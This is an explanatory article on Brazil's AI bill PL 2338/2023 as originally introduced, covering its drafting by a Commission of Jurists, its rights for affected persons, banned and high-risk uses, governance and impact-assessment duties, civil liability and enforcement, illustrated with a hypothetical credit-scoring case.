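# Brazil's AI bill PL 2338/2023 as Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it

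## Where did the bill come from, and what was it meant to achieve?

Projeto de Lei 2338/2023, or PL 2338/2023, is a Brazilian bill on the use of artificial intelligence. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Federal Senate, filed it in May 2023. A commission of legal experts had drafted its 45 articles the year before. In December 2024 the Senate passed a much altered version (the Senate-approved text), which went to the Chamber of Deputies under the same number. A summary of "PL 2338" may therefore describe either version, and a statement about one is often wrong about the other.

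Pacheco is a lawyer who sat in the Chamber of Deputies before the state of Minas Gerais elected him to the Senate. As president of the Senate from February 2021 to February 2025, he created the commission, received its draft and filed it as a bill under his own name. He has since left Congress. On 30 September 2026, he took a seat on the Tribunal de Contas da União, the federal court that audits public spending, as Agência Brasil reported in *Rodrigo Pacheco toma posse como ministro do TCU* (2026).

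PL 2338/2023 began as a draft *substitutivo*, a new text that replaces a bill's whole wording. Either house of Brazil's Congress may make such a replacement, and a bill needs the approval of both houses. Under Article 65 of the Constitution, the house where a bill starts votes first and the other reviews it. If the reviewing house approves the text unchanged, the bill goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. If the reviewing house rejects the text, the bill fails. If it amends the text, the bill returns to the first house, which decides on the changes.

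### The three earlier bills

Congress already had three AI bills before it when Pacheco introduced his. Pacheco (2023) briefly describes each in the written justification attached to *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*. PL 5051/2019, by Senator Styvenson Valentim, set out principles for the use of AI in Brazil. PL 21/2020, by the federal deputy Eduardo Bismarck, set out foundations, principles and guidelines for developing and applying it. PL 872/2021, by Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, dealt with the use of AI.

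PL 21/2020 mattered most because the Chamber had already passed it, so Senate approval without changes would have sent it to the president for signature. According to The Brazilian Report, an English-language news outlet, the bill offered principles without specific rights or obligations. It would have allowed later regulators to add rules on AI only when absolutely necessary and only after a regulatory impact assessment. It also encouraged public authorities to use AI, for instance by making their systems work together and by investing in research. The outlet reports that the Senate worried that the bill was moving too fast and was not robust enough for the problems AI raised.

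The commission that wrote the alternative had more specific complaints. Its chair, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, told a hearing of Congress's advisory council on social communication on 5 June 2023 that the Chamber's rules on civil liability (who pays when an AI system does harm) broke with Brazilian legal tradition and with rules already in force. Laura Schertel Mendes, the commission's rapporteur, told the same hearing that civil society and many experts had pressed for concrete rules that could guide companies and users, not only principles. The hearing is transcribed in the Senado Federal's *2ª Reunião* (2023).

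That testimony is hardly neutral, and Fabrício da Mota Alves, a colleague on the commission, was kinder to the older text. At a hearing on 17 October 2023, he complained that people were treating the two bills as rivals and insisted that the jurists had built on Bismarck's text and improved it (Senado Federal, *5ª Reunião*, 2023). Palhares and Villela (2023), two lawyers at the firm BMA, give this some support in *Proposta de regulação da Inteligência Artificial é apresentada ao Senado Federal*. They noted that the commission's report drew on recommendations of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, as Bismarck's bill, PL 21/2020, had. But Bismarck's bill made new regulation a last resort, while Pacheco's would let a federal authority add to the lists of restricted uses.

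### The Commission of Jurists

The Senate began handling the three bills together on 3 February 2022. On 17 February, at the suggestion of Senator Eduardo Gomes, Pacheco created the Commission of Jurists to prepare a replacement text for all three. The commission held its first meeting on 30 March, according to the rapporteur's summary in a Senado Federal transcript.

The Commission had 18 members, whom Pacheco describes as specialists in civil law and digital law. Cueva is a judge of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, Brazil's highest court for most questions that do not concern the Constitution. Schertel Mendes, the rapporteur responsible for the report, is a law professor at the University of Brasília. Several members had direct experience of data protection. Miriam Wimmer, for example, spoke at a Senate hearing in October 2023 as a director of the ANPD, the national authority that enforces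 Brazil's data protection law. Danilo Doneda died on 4 December 2022, two days before the Commission delivered its report, which his colleagues dedicated to him, according to IDP's *Projeto de lei é apresentado para regulação da inteligência artificial no Brasil*.

The Commission held public hearings and an international seminar, and invited written submissions from anyone. It received 102, which it analysed one by one and sorted by proposal. It also asked the Senate's legislative advisers to study AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries. Pacheco says the Commission heard more than seventy experts from civil society, government, universities and business. Schertel Mendes gave the number as more than sixty in a June 2023 slide presentation.

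On 6 December 2022, at its eleventh meeting, the Commission presented its final report and gave Pacheco a copy. According to the Senado Federal's file on the Commission, the report fills pages 4 to 915 of a supplement to the official journal. The draft law is a small part of it. Cueva thought one of the report's great merits was that it collected the suggestions of everyone who had wanted to speak.

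Cueva also recalled that many people at first thought it rash to write a general law for a technology whose outline and effects nobody could yet describe. He answered by comparing AI to aviation, where the safety rules changed as aeroplanes went from wood and cloth to aluminium and then to jets. By his account, the doubts vanished when ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. The Commission had nearly finished by then, and it delivered its draft within days of the launch.

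The draft drew on both Brazilian and European law, as Cueva openly acknowledged. Its list of rights follows Brazilian statutes such as the Consumer Defence Code of 1990 and the Marco Civil da Internet, the country's basic internet law. Schertel Mendes also pointed to the LGPD, the general data protection law of 2018. She thought the LGPD covered only some stages of an AI system's life, such as the automated decision at the end, and that the new law should cover the whole cycle from training to use. The draft's sorting of AI by risk follows the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021, which grouped uses of AI by the danger they posed and attached stricter duties to the more dangerous ones. The European institutions were still negotiating that act when Pacheco filed his bill, and Brazilians later argued over how closely the bill copied it.

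### From replacement text to new bill

On 8 December 2022 the Senate ordered the Commission's report attached to the three existing bills, as one would expect for material for a replacement text. Five months later Pacheco filed the draft as his own bill. In the justification he thanks the jurists for sharing "the final text, which I now present".

The obvious sources do not explain why Pacheco changed course and introduced the text as his own bill. His justification does not address the question. Cueva told the Senado Federal hearing in June only that a text first intended as a replacement had become a Senate bill under Pacheco's authorship, and Schertel Mendes said in October that the draft "ended up becoming" PL 2338.

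Under Article 65, the house where a bill starts makes the final decision on the other house's amendments. Because PL 2338/2023 started in the Senate, the Chamber reviews it and the Senate decides on the Chamber's amendments. If the Senate had rewritten PL 21/2020 instead, the Chamber would have made the final decision on the changes, because that bill started there. The Senate joined the older bills to PL 2338/2023 in August 2023 and shelved them when it passed its own text in December 2024.

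The Senate docketed the bill and sent it for publication on 3 May 2023, according to its own log of the bill's progress, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal). The monitoring service Digital Policy Alert puts the same date on its English translation, *Brazil* (2023). Palhares and Villela (2023), in *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial é apresentado no Senado Federal*, give 3 April as the filing date, probably by mistaking the month. DataGuidance's *Brazil* (2023) reports that the Senate publicised the bill on 12 May.

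### What Pacheco wanted from it

In his justification for the bill, Pacheco states two aims. The first is to give rights to the weakest party, the person whom AI systems already affect every day. His examples include the content and advertising people see online and the checks that decide whether they qualify for credit or a public programme. The second aim is legal certainty. Companies that know what the law requires, and that one authority will supervise it, can predict how it will apply and invest accordingly.

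Pacheco then argues briefly for the premise on which the whole bill rests, that there is no trade-off between protecting fundamental rights, work and human dignity and encouraging economic activity and new value chains. He expects the two aims to harmonise under the Constitution, and he points to the bill's design, which regulates a use of AI more strictly the more harm it could do. On that view, developers of harmless software have little to fear, and those whose software is risky benefit from knowing the rules in advance.

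The jurists spoke less confidently. According to a Senado Federal transcript of their closing meeting, they hoped they had not erred by doing too much or too little. In June 2023, Schertel Mendes spoke of "a very delicate balance", which implies that the aims being balanced can conflict. The premise is harder to defend as a claim that no individual rule hinders innovation than as a forecast that clear rules would, overall, help Brazilian innovation more than compliance costs would hurt it.

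On copyright, Pacheco writes that data should be a common good and circulate to train AI systems, but without loss to the works' rights holders. The bill therefore permits some automated copying of copyrighted works, under conditions meant to protect the owners' economic interests.

By January 2024 Pacheco was describing the bill more bluntly. At a business forum in Zurich he said that its 45 articles existed "so that there is a limit" on artificial intelligence, as the Correio Braziliense's *IA ganha destaque no debate do Congresso* (2024) reported. The newspaper presented the bill partly as a response to the fear of fabricated audio and video in the campaign for that October's municipal elections. Pacheco had not emphasized limits when he introduced the bill in May 2023, but the remark does not contradict the justification, since the original text prohibits some uses outright.

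### The nine chapters

Pacheco describes the bill as combining risk-based and rights-based regulation. Some rights and duties apply to every AI system, while others apply only where the risks are higher. The bill has nine chapters.

| Chapter | Articles | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1–4 | Purpose, foundations, principles and definitions |
| II | 5–12 | Rights of affected persons |
| III | 13–18 | Risk: the supplier's preliminary assessment, excessive risk and high risk |
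| IV | 19–26 | Internal governance, and the algorithmic impact assessment (a documented study of risks and remedies) |
| V | 27–29 | Civil liability |
| VI | 30 | Voluntary codes of good practice |
| VII | 31 | Reports of serious incidents |
| VIII | 32–43 | Competent authority, penalties, measures for innovation, public database of high-risk systems |
| IX | 44–45 | Relation to other law; entry into force one year after publication |

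The headings can mislead. The copyright exception, for instance, is in Article 42, among the innovation measures of a chapter on supervision and enforcement.

Chapter I of the bill lists ten foundations, starting with the centrality of the human person, followed by good faith and twelve principles. Many of these, such as transparency, reliability and human oversight, would fit any AI charter of the period. The definitions in Article 4 matter more because they determine who and what the other chapters cover.

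### AI system, supplier and operator

Article 4 defines an AI system as a computational system, with some degree of autonomy, designed to infer how to achieve a given set of objectives. It may use machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples; logic and knowledge representation, the older method of reasoning from stated facts and rules; or both. It takes input from machines or people, and its purpose, in the English translation, is to produce "predictions, recommendations or decisions that can influence the virtual or real environment".

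Walter Carnielli, a logician at the University of Campinas who spoke at the June hearing, thought the reference to methods was too narrow because a future system might run on quantum or biological principles and fall outside the definition. He suggested that the law define AI by its consequences or leave it undefined.

A supplier is any person or body, public or private, that develops or commissions an AI system in order to market it or use it in a service under its own name or brand, whether for payment or free. An operator is any person or body that uses an AI system in its own name or for its own benefit, except in a personal, non-professional activity. If a company sells a diagnostic program to a hospital, the company is the supplier and the hospital is the operator. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring program and runs it on loan applicants is both. Someone who asks a chatbot for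 holiday ideas is neither. The bill refers to suppliers and operators together as "AI agents", which here does not mean the software that now goes by that name.

Chapter II gives rights to affected persons, such as the patient and the loan applicant, but Article 4 does not define the term. It does define direct and indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a particular group at a disadvantage without good reason. Pacheco took these definitions from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which Brazil had promulgated in 2022. Schertel Mendes attributed the emphasis on discrimination to the structural inequality of Brazilian society.

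The bill's most consequential gap is in its definition of an AI system, which mentions predictions, recommendations and decisions but not generated text, images or sound. Some chatbots could still fall under the bill, since a language model that ranks job applicants is producing recommendations. A lawyer could also argue that everything a language model writes is a prediction, because it works by estimating which words are likely to come next. Under Article 13, suppliers of "general-purpose" systems must include the intended uses in their preliminary assessment, but no article defines that term.

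Cases are harder when the content itself causes the harm. At the Senado Federal hearing, one of Schertel Mendes's examples of why Brazil needed the law was generative AI that had invented accusations of sexual harassment against real people. An invented accusation is not a prediction, a recommendation or a decision in the ordinary sense of those words, so a court would have had to stretch one of them to cover it. Cueva assured the same hearing that the bill was flexible enough to adapt to generative AI, but he did not point to a provision that would allow this.

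## What could people demand, and which uses were banned or high-risk?

Chapter II of the bill lists what an affected person may demand from the supplier or operator of an AI system. Chapter III bans a few uses and classifies others as high risk, which brings stricter duties. Mendes and Kira (2023), in *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, count the guarantee of individual rights as a notable difference from the EU's AI Act. Laura Schertel Mendes was the Commission's rapporteur, so she was describing her own draft, but Article 6 supports their point by letting people defend their rights before administrative bodies or in court, alone or collectively.

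Pacheco explains that some of the bill's rights apply only when a system has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on someone, so the system need not be classed as high-risk. If a social network's software closes someone's account, that person could contest the decision by showing a significant impact, even though policing accounts is not on the high-risk list.

*Key Themes in AI Regulation* (Bioni, Garrote and Guedes, 2023) divides the articles the same way. Bruno Bioni also sat on the Commission.

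| Article | Right | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Information beforehand | Every system |
| 8 | Explanation on request | Every system |
| 9 | Contesting a result and having it reviewed | Relevant legal effects or significant impact |
| 10 | Human intervention or review on request | Relevant legal effects or significant impact |
| 11 | Final decision by a human | Impact irreversible or hard to reverse, or risk to life or physical integrity |
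| 12 | Fair treatment without discrimination | Every system |

Article 5 adds a right to privacy and data protection, but leaves its content to other laws.

### Information, explanation and equal treatment

Article 7 gives affected persons a right to clear information before "contracting or using" a system. This includes whether the decision is automated, what the system does and how it could affect them, who operates it, what part humans play, which categories of personal data it uses, and how accurate and secure it is. The timing suits customers who contract or use a system themselves better than it suits loan applicants, because the bank is the one that contracts or uses the scoring program. A court would probably have required notice before the bank ran the program, since otherwise Article 7 would not help many of the people Chapter II exists to protect.

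Systems meant for children, older people or people with disabilities must be simple enough for them to understand both the systems and their own rights. Article 7 also entitles people to know when they are in a place that uses emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their faces or bodies. The consumer group Idec had already won a case over a similar practice under Brazilian consumer law, against ViaQuatro, which runs a São Paulo metro line, for collecting biometric data for advertising without informed consent. The company had to pay R$500,000, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* (2023), from the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice at New York University's law school.

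Article 8 lets a person ask why an AI system produced a particular result. The answer must cover the main factors behind the result, the system's logic, how much the system contributed to the decision, the data and their source and, where appropriate, the weight of each criterion in that person's case. It must also tell the person how to contest the result and request human intervention. The explanation must be free, in language the person can understand, and provided within fifteen days. Complex cases allow one extension of the same length, for a maximum of thirty days.

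Article 8 did not require the result to be important. A shopper could have asked why a website recommended a certain pair of shoes, and the shop would have had to answer by the same deadline as a bank. The article also did not mention trade secrets, although Article 20 protected them in a similar duty for high-risk systems. A company could have argued for withholding its scoring formula, but it would have had no clear rule to rely on.

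Article 12 prohibits implementing or using any system that could lead to direct, indirect, illegal or abusive discrimination. A hiring program that marks down applicants from certain neighbourhoods could discriminate indirectly, by excluding Black applicants without processing data about their race. Treating groups differently is still lawful if someone can demonstrate a reasonable and legitimate aim. Bioni and colleagues give racial quotas as an example.

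Article 12's ban on AI systems that could discriminate is the bill's broadest, though it is outside the section on prohibited uses. Few suppliers could show that their system could never discriminate, so the ban's reach would have depended largely on how likely discrimination had to be. Article 5 also includes a right to have discriminatory biases corrected, but Article 12 provides no procedure for obtaining a correction.

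### Contesting a result and reaching a human

Article 9 allows a person to contest a decision, recommendation or prediction that meets the threshold in the table and to have it reviewed. The person may also correct wrong or outdated data and ask for the deletion of data the system did not need. Grounds for a challenge include unsuitable data, statistically unreliable methods and inferences that do not adequately consider someone's individual characteristics. That last ground could apply very widely, because a person's statistical score is always based partly on how similar people have behaved.

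Article 20 of the LGPD already gives people the right to a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data, if those decisions affect their interests. In *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)*, ANPD staff Machado, Anjos and colleagues (2023) warned that the bill's threshold was stricter and that the bill didn't mention Article 20. They expected this to create legal uncertainty.

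The bill's right of review overlapped with the one in the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law, but would not have replaced it, since Article 44 preserves rights found in other laws. Article 9 would also have extended protection to cases where a bank clerk follows an AI system's recommendation, while the LGPD covers only fully automated decisions. A borrower refused a loan might therefore have had two rights of review with different tests.

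Article 10 adds the right to ask for human intervention or review, including where the system has built a profile of the person. If human review is "proven to be impossible", in the English translation of Pacheco's text, the operator must find an effective alternative that re-examines the decision, takes the person's arguments into account and repairs any damage. Expense alone would hardly meet that standard, though platforms that make millions of decisions a day would have been the most likely to argue that human review was too expensive. The article does not specify who judges the proof or whether a second program could re-examine the decision.

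Article 11 requires humans to take a significant part in the process and make the final decision when a result may be irreversible or hard to reverse, or when a decision may endanger life or physical integrity. People do not have to request this protection, and the exception for impossibility does not apply to it.

Taken literally, Article 11 would have kept driverless cars off the road, even though the bill permits them as a high-risk use. A car's choice between braking and swerving may endanger life, and no human can approve it in time. Article 5 might resolve the conflict, because it ties human participation to the context and the state of the art. A court could also have accepted human control over the car's design and testing.

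Mendes and Kira hoped a later version would specify how people could exercise these rights. The original text left most of the procedures to the competent authority.

### How a supplier would classify a system

Article 13, which opens Chapter III, requires suppliers to classify the risk of every AI system before putting it on the market or into service, and to keep a record if the result is not high risk. No official has to approve the classification first. Chile's bill of the period was stricter. Bioni and colleagues note that it would have required developers, suppliers and users to get permission from a national commission.

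The Brazilian authority could later reclassify a system, after giving notice, and could order an algorithmic impact assessment as part of an investigation. If it reclassified the system as high-risk, the impact assessment and the stricter duties would become compulsory. A supplier whose original assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue would also risk a penalty.

The weakness is that Article 22 requires suppliers and operators to send the authority their assessments only for systems they have classed as high risk. A private company would have a reason to choose a lower rating, and if it wrongly rated its product as harmless, it would keep the record in its own files. The authority would then have to discover the mistake through a complaint, an incident or its own inquiries.

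### Three bans and their qualifying words

Article 14 prohibits three uses as excessive risk. The first is subliminal techniques that aim to make people behave in ways harmful to their own health or safety, or have that effect. The second is exploiting the vulnerabilities of a specific group, such as those linked to age or disability, to induce such behaviour.

Both bans also cover inducing people to act "against the foundations of this Law", which range from human rights to environmental protection and free competition. This wording could make the bans very wide and gives companies little idea of where they end. The bill does not define "subliminal" either. The European drafts that Bioni and colleagues compared with the bill relied on harm to the person or to someone else, which is narrower and easier to apply.

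Under the third ban, on social scoring, public authorities may not rank people by their social behaviour or personality through a "universal" score that determines access to goods, services and public policies. Bioni and colleagues describe the best-known example, a pilot in the Chinese city of Rongcheng. Residents started with 1,000 points. They lost 50 for spreading malicious information online and gained 40 for winning a national sports or cultural competition.

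The ban on social scoring applied only to public authorities, unlike the versions of the AI Act that the EU's Council and Parliament backed in 2022 and 2023. It also covered only illegitimate or disproportionate scoring, so a government could have defended a universal score as a proportionate means to a lawful end.

### Facial recognition by the police

Article 15 deals with remote biometric identification, chiefly cameras that scan a crowd and match faces to a database. It applies to public security work in places open to the public, where the scanning is continuous. The police could use such a system only if a specific federal law provided for it and a judge authorised it in connection with an individual criminal case. The use would also have to fall under one of three headings:

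- prosecuting a crime with a maximum prison sentence of more than two years;
- searching for victims of crime or missing persons;
- a crime in progress, where the police catch someone in the act.

The federal law would have to make an official check each match before anyone acted against the person identified.

Bioni and colleagues call this a moratorium, because live scanning by the police would be unlawful until Congress passed the further law. According to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, the Commission discussed a complete ban on facial recognition for public security in public spaces but did not adopt it. The case for a ban rested partly on racial disparities in arrests. Mendes and Kira report that 90% of the people Brazilian police arrested through facial recognition in 2019 were Black. Errors would therefore fall mostly on Black people, although the figure does not show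 how many of the matches were wrong, or how far it reflects where the police put their cameras.

The three cases fit the other conditions badly. A missing person may not be the victim of any crime, so a judge may have no criminal case to connect the order to. A crime in progress is usually over before a judge can rule. The later federal law might have solved both problems. The article covers continuous identification, so it seems not to apply to searches of recorded footage. It also doesn't apply to shopping centres and stadiums unless they are doing public security work, but their systems would count as high risk under Article 17.

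### The fourteen high-risk uses

Article 17 classifies systems by purpose. The same image-recognition model could be high risk in a hospital and unlisted in a photo album.

| Field | Uses listed in Article 17 |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, transport and emergencies | Safety devices in critical infrastructure such as traffic control, water and electricity (I); dispatching emergency services (VI); autonomous vehicles that may endanger people (VIII) |
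| Education and work | Admission to and assessment in education or training (II); recruitment, promotion, dismissal, allocation of tasks and monitoring of workers (III) |
| Services and credit | Eligibility for essential public and private services (IV); creditworthiness (V) |
| Health | Health applications, including aids to diagnosis and procedures (IX) |
| Identity and borders | Biometric identification (X); migration and border control (XIV) |
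| Justice and policing | Help for judicial authorities in establishing facts and applying the law (VII); criminal investigation and public security, including the risk that a person will offend (XI); searching large datasets for crime patterns (XII); judging evidence and predicting offences from personal profiles (XIII) |

Some entries on the high-risk list are broad. "Applications in the area of health" would cover software that books appointments as well as software that reads scans. Under the European Parliament's June 2023 version of the EU AI Act, a listed use counted as high risk only if it also posed a significant risk of harm. In the Brazilian list, only the entry on autonomous vehicles has a comparable condition.

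The high-risk list includes neither content recommendation nor targeted advertising, though Pacheco had used both as examples of AI in daily life. European negotiators left social media companies' recommendation systems off their list because another EU law, the Digital Services Act, dealt with them. Mendes and Kira point out that Brazil had no equivalent law and that its own bill on platforms had stalled.

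Later summaries differ most from the original text on crime prediction, the last row of the table. The original text classed predicting from a personal profile that someone would commit a crime as high risk, which made it lawful under certain conditions. Article 17 lists estimating someone's risk of reoffending among the high-risk uses. Bioni and colleagues thought the bill would prohibit predictive policing, reasoning that Article 15 confines biometric identification to individual criminal cases, but software can estimate the risk of reoffending without recognising a face. The European Parliament's version banned such assessments when they relied only on profiling. Brazil's Senate-approved text also prohibited crime prediction, as Vilela reported in the newspaper BSB Capital.

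### Adding to the lists

Under Article 18, the competent authority may add uses to the banned or high-risk list if at least one of nine criteria applies. Four concern harm: how severe it could be, whether it could be reversed, whether a similar system has already caused damage, and whether the system could impair rights or access to a service. Three others concern the scale of use, effects on a vulnerable group, and whether the system is too opaque to supervise. The last two concern personal data: how easily the system can identify people and whether they could reasonably expect confidentiality. Before adding a use, the authority must consult any regulator of the sector, hold a public consultation and hearing, and analyse the regulatory impact.

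These steps are demanding, but the criteria are easy to meet. Any popular app, for example, would meet the one on large-scale use. The article also applies the same nine criteria to the banned and high-risk lists and gives no test for choosing between them, so the authority could have banned a use for the same reasons that would have justified calling it high risk. The article provides for adding uses to the lists but not for removing them, whereas the European Commission would have been able to do both under the AI Act.

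It is less clear whether suppliers would have had to apply the criteria themselves. Bioni and colleagues read Article 17 as a list of examples, so that an unlisted system could still be high risk under Article 18. Article 13 supports this reading, because under it suppliers would have had to consider the criteria in the whole chapter. But Article 18 is addressed only to the authority, and if meeting a single criterion were enough, almost every successful product would be high risk. The text makes more sense if the list was fixed and only the authority could extend it.

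Article 16 instructs the authority to regulate systems of excessive risk, which Article 14 prohibits. This probably means that the authority had to spell out the bans, for instance by defining a subliminal technique, because the Portuguese verb, *regulamentar*, often means issuing detailed rules to implement a law. Read literally, Article 16 implies that some of these systems could operate under rules, but under Article 36 anyone who develops, supplies or uses one faces at least a fine. The wording of Article 16 still leaves some doubt.

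Article 36 also doesn't match Article 14. It penalizes developing and supplying excessive-risk systems, but Article 14 prohibits only implementing and using them. A company that built a social-scoring system but never deployed it would have broken no explicit ban, yet could have faced the penalty for excessive risk.

### General-purpose systems

Classifying AI systems by purpose works poorly when a system has no single purpose. Bioni and colleagues identify this as perhaps the greatest challenge of generative AI, which has many uses that are not always predictable. The bill as introduced addresses such systems only in Article 13's rule on assessing their intended uses. By June 2023, the European Parliament had added specific duties for suppliers of foundation models, the large models that other companies build products on.

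Suppose a company assesses the risks of using its chatbot for drafting and translation, and a recruitment agency then uses it to rank job applicants. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so the agency is arguably operating a high-risk system. But under Article 13 only the supplier has to assess the risk, and only before release, while Article 22 requires an impact assessment when that earlier assessment has found high risk. The agency could therefore argue that it doesn't have to do an impact assessment. The authority could respond by reclassifying the chatbot, but Article 13 provides for reclassifying the system, not one customer's use of it. The stricter duties might then apply to the chatbot as a whole, including for customers who use it only to translate letters.

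## What would companies and public bodies have had to do, and who would have enforced it?

A company's obligations under the bill depended mainly on the risk class of its system. In a hypothetical case, a private bank builds a program that scores loan applicants, which makes the bank both supplier and operator. Lúcia, a courier, applies for R$30,000 to buy a van, and the program rejects her application.

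The original text lists judging creditworthiness as high-risk, so the bank's preliminary assessment should come out as high risk. By July 2024 the Senate was working on a version that left credit rating off the list, and CGI.br (2024), Brazil's internet steering committee, counted the omission among the disputed points.

### Duties on every system

Article 19 applies to suppliers and operators of any AI system. They must make it clear to people that they are dealing with AI and disclose how they govern the system. They must manage data to prevent discriminatory bias and keep training data separate from test data. They must also secure the system, comply with data protection law and design for privacy from the start. These duties last from the system's design until it goes out of service.

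Several of these duties require only "adequate" measures, so their effect would have depended largely on the detailed rules the competent authority wrote later. Article 32 lets the authority set different conditions for small companies and startups.

### What high risk added

Article 20 also requires the bank to document how its program works and why its developers built it that way. Technical documentation must exist before the program scores its first real applicant. The program must log its own operation so that someone can check its accuracy and look for discrimination. The bank must also test the program's reliability.

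The duty on data was the most specific. If a bank's loan officers used to refuse people from poor districts, a program that learned from their decisions would probably refuse them too. The bank would have had to look for and correct such biases, including those of the people who collected and labelled the data. It would also have needed an "inclusive" development team, though Article 20 set no criteria for this.

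The people supervising the program must be able to understand its limits, interpret its results, overrule it and stop it. They should also know that people tend to trust a computer's answer too readily. A credit officer at Lúcia's bank would therefore need the information and authority to approve her loan against the program's recommendation.

Article 20 gives suppliers and operators the same list of duties without dividing the work between them. A bank that bought its program would have to document design decisions that only the vendor knew about, though a bank that built its own would not have this problem. The European Commission's 2021 proposal avoided the problem by giving users of high-risk systems a separate, shorter list.

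### Public bodies

Article 21 adds duties for federal, state and municipal bodies that buy, develop or use high-risk systems. Before using one, they must hold a public consultation and a public hearing, and disclose the data, the general logic and the test results. They must record who used the system, in which case and for what purpose. Citizens must have easy access to an explanation and a review by a responsible official. State-owned banks such as Caixa Econômica Federal would arguably have had to do all this for credit scoring, but their private competitors would not.

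Public bodies would also have had to publish their preliminary assessments of every AI system, whatever its risk. Journalists and campaigners could then have challenged a low risk rating, which they could not have done with a private company's unpublished assessment.

A public body must stop using a system if it cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks that its impact assessment identifies. This rule most naturally covers public bodies only, because it is in a paragraph of Article 21, which sets duties for public bodies. A private company must describe and justify the risk that remains. No article expressly requires it to stop using the system, although the authority could suspend the system as a penalty.

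Before using biometrics, a public body would have had to issue a regulation protecting people against discrimination. It also could not have processed data on race, colour or ethnicity unless a law expressly allowed it. Checking whether a face-recognition system makes more mistakes with Black people usually requires knowing who in the test is Black, so a strict reading of the ban would have obstructed the bias tests that the same article required.

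### The algorithmic impact assessment

Under Article 23, the people assessing the impact of a high-risk system would have needed technical, scientific and legal knowledge and "functional independence". They could have been the organization's own employees, presumably as long as the managers responsible for the system did not control their conclusions. The authority would have decided when outsiders had to do or audit the assessment.

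Machado and colleagues noted that the bill sets out a method for the assessment without defining the term. Article 24 names four steps and separately lists what the assessment must record. For the bank, the two fit together roughly like this:

1. **Preparation.** The assessors establish what the program is for, how it works and whom it affects.
2. **Understanding the risks.** They record known and foreseeable risks, the benefits, how likely and how severe the harm would be, and how many people it could reach. If the bank scores 400,000 people a year and 1% of the scores rest on wrong data, 4,000 people a year are at risk of an unjustified refusal.
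3. **Mitigation.** They record the tests, the corrective measures, the staff training and the risk that is left. The bank might require an officer to check any refusal that depends on a single old debt.
4. **Monitoring.** The bank repeats the exercise throughout the program's life, at intervals the authority sets, and consults interested parties at each update.

Where harm could be irreversible, the assessors must consider even incomplete or speculative evidence. If the bank discovers an unexpected risk to people's rights after launch, it must immediately tell the authority and the people affected.

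Article 22 sets no deadline for sending the preliminary and impact assessments to the authority, and does not require the bank to wait for a reply. The order of the steps implies that the preliminary assessment should come before launch, but an explicit rule would have been safer.

Much of this work would have overlapped with the LGPD, which already lets the ANPD require a report on the risks of processing personal data. Machado and colleagues expected facial recognition and health applications to need both documents.

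Article 26 makes the conclusions public, subject to trade secrets. They must cover the system's purpose and context, the measures against risk, the remaining risk, and any participation by affected groups. Under Article 43, the authority would put the public documents in an online database of high-risk systems. Lúcia could look up what the bank thought might go wrong, but probably not the scoring formula. Test results are not among the required contents.

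### Reporting serious incidents

Article 31 would require suppliers and operators to report serious security incidents to the authority, including risks to life, interruptions of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious violations of fundamental rights. The authority would set the deadline and could order the company to reverse or limit the effects.

One mistaken refusal would hardly count as a reportable incident. The bank would have a much clearer duty to report if it found that its program had marked down thousands of Black applicants, although a lawyer might still object that biased scoring is not a "security" incident. A leak of applicants' files could require two reports, since the LGPD has its own rule on notifying the ANPD.

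### Who pays for harm

Lúcia asks for an explanation and learns that the program counted the unpaid debt of another woman with the same name. She contests the result, the bank corrects its data, and an officer approves the loan. By then she has lost a R$3,000 deposit on the van.

Article 27 requires suppliers and operators to repair in full the damage their systems cause, regardless of how autonomous the systems are. Liability is strict for high-risk and excessive-risk systems, so Lúcia does not have to prove that the bank was careless. She still has to show that the program caused her a loss. A refusal alone would not be enough, because nobody is entitled to a loan, but the deposit is a measurable loss that followed from the error.

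For other systems, the bill would have presumed that whoever caused the damage was at fault, and the company could have avoided liability by proving that it took proper care. Article 27 also reversed the burden of proof in the victim's favour. Because the presumption of fault already spared victims from proving carelessness, a court would have had to decide whether the reversal only repeated that point or also spared them from proving that the system caused the harm.

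Under Article 28, a company can defend itself by proving that it did not put the system into circulation, use it or profit from it. Or it can prove that the damage came solely from the victim, a third party or a *caso fortuito externo*, an unforeseeable event outside the risks of its own business. A flood might qualify, but a bug in the company's own software almost certainly would not. The English translation of Pacheco's text renders the phrase as "fortuitous event or force majeure", which omits the requirement that the event be external.

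The bank's best argument would be that a credit bureau had supplied the wrong record. That argument would probably fail because the bureau was not the sole cause of the refusal. The bank chose to rely on the record, and its program issued the refusal on that basis.

Under strict liability, each company is liable "to the extent of their participation in the damage". If the bank had bought the program from a vendor, Lúcia might have had to work out how much of her loss each company caused. Article 29 reduces this problem by preserving the Consumer Defence Code for consumer relations. Brazilian courts apply the Code to banks, and it generally lets a consumer claim the whole loss from any of the businesses that caused it.

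### The authority and the sandbox

The competent authority would have written the detailed rules on how people exercise their rights, how companies assess impact and how high-risk systems obtain certification. It would also have inspected companies, heard complaints and imposed penalties. It could have negotiated settlements with companies and demanded information from public bodies about their systems. Lúcia could have petitioned it if the bank had failed to resolve her complaint in time.

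The authority's rules would have needed much the same public consultation and impact analysis as additions to the risk lists. The authority would also have had to maintain a permanent forum with sector regulators, which for the bank meant the Central Bank. Article 33 makes the authority the "central body" for applying the law, but the bill has no procedure for settling a disagreement between the authority and the Central Bank, and each could have expected the other to give way on matters of credit.

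The authority could also approve regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under supervision, usually with some rules relaxed. An applicant had to describe what was new about its project, what improvement it expected and how it would wind the project down. The bill does not say which duties the authority could relax. Participants would have remained liable for harm to others, so if the bank had been testing its program in a sandbox, it would still have owed Lúcia her deposit.

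Machado and colleagues approved of leaving the details of sandboxes open, since regulators in health or telecommunications could then design their own. They wanted the ANPD to have a guaranteed role whenever a test used personal data, like the role the European proposal gave data protection authorities.

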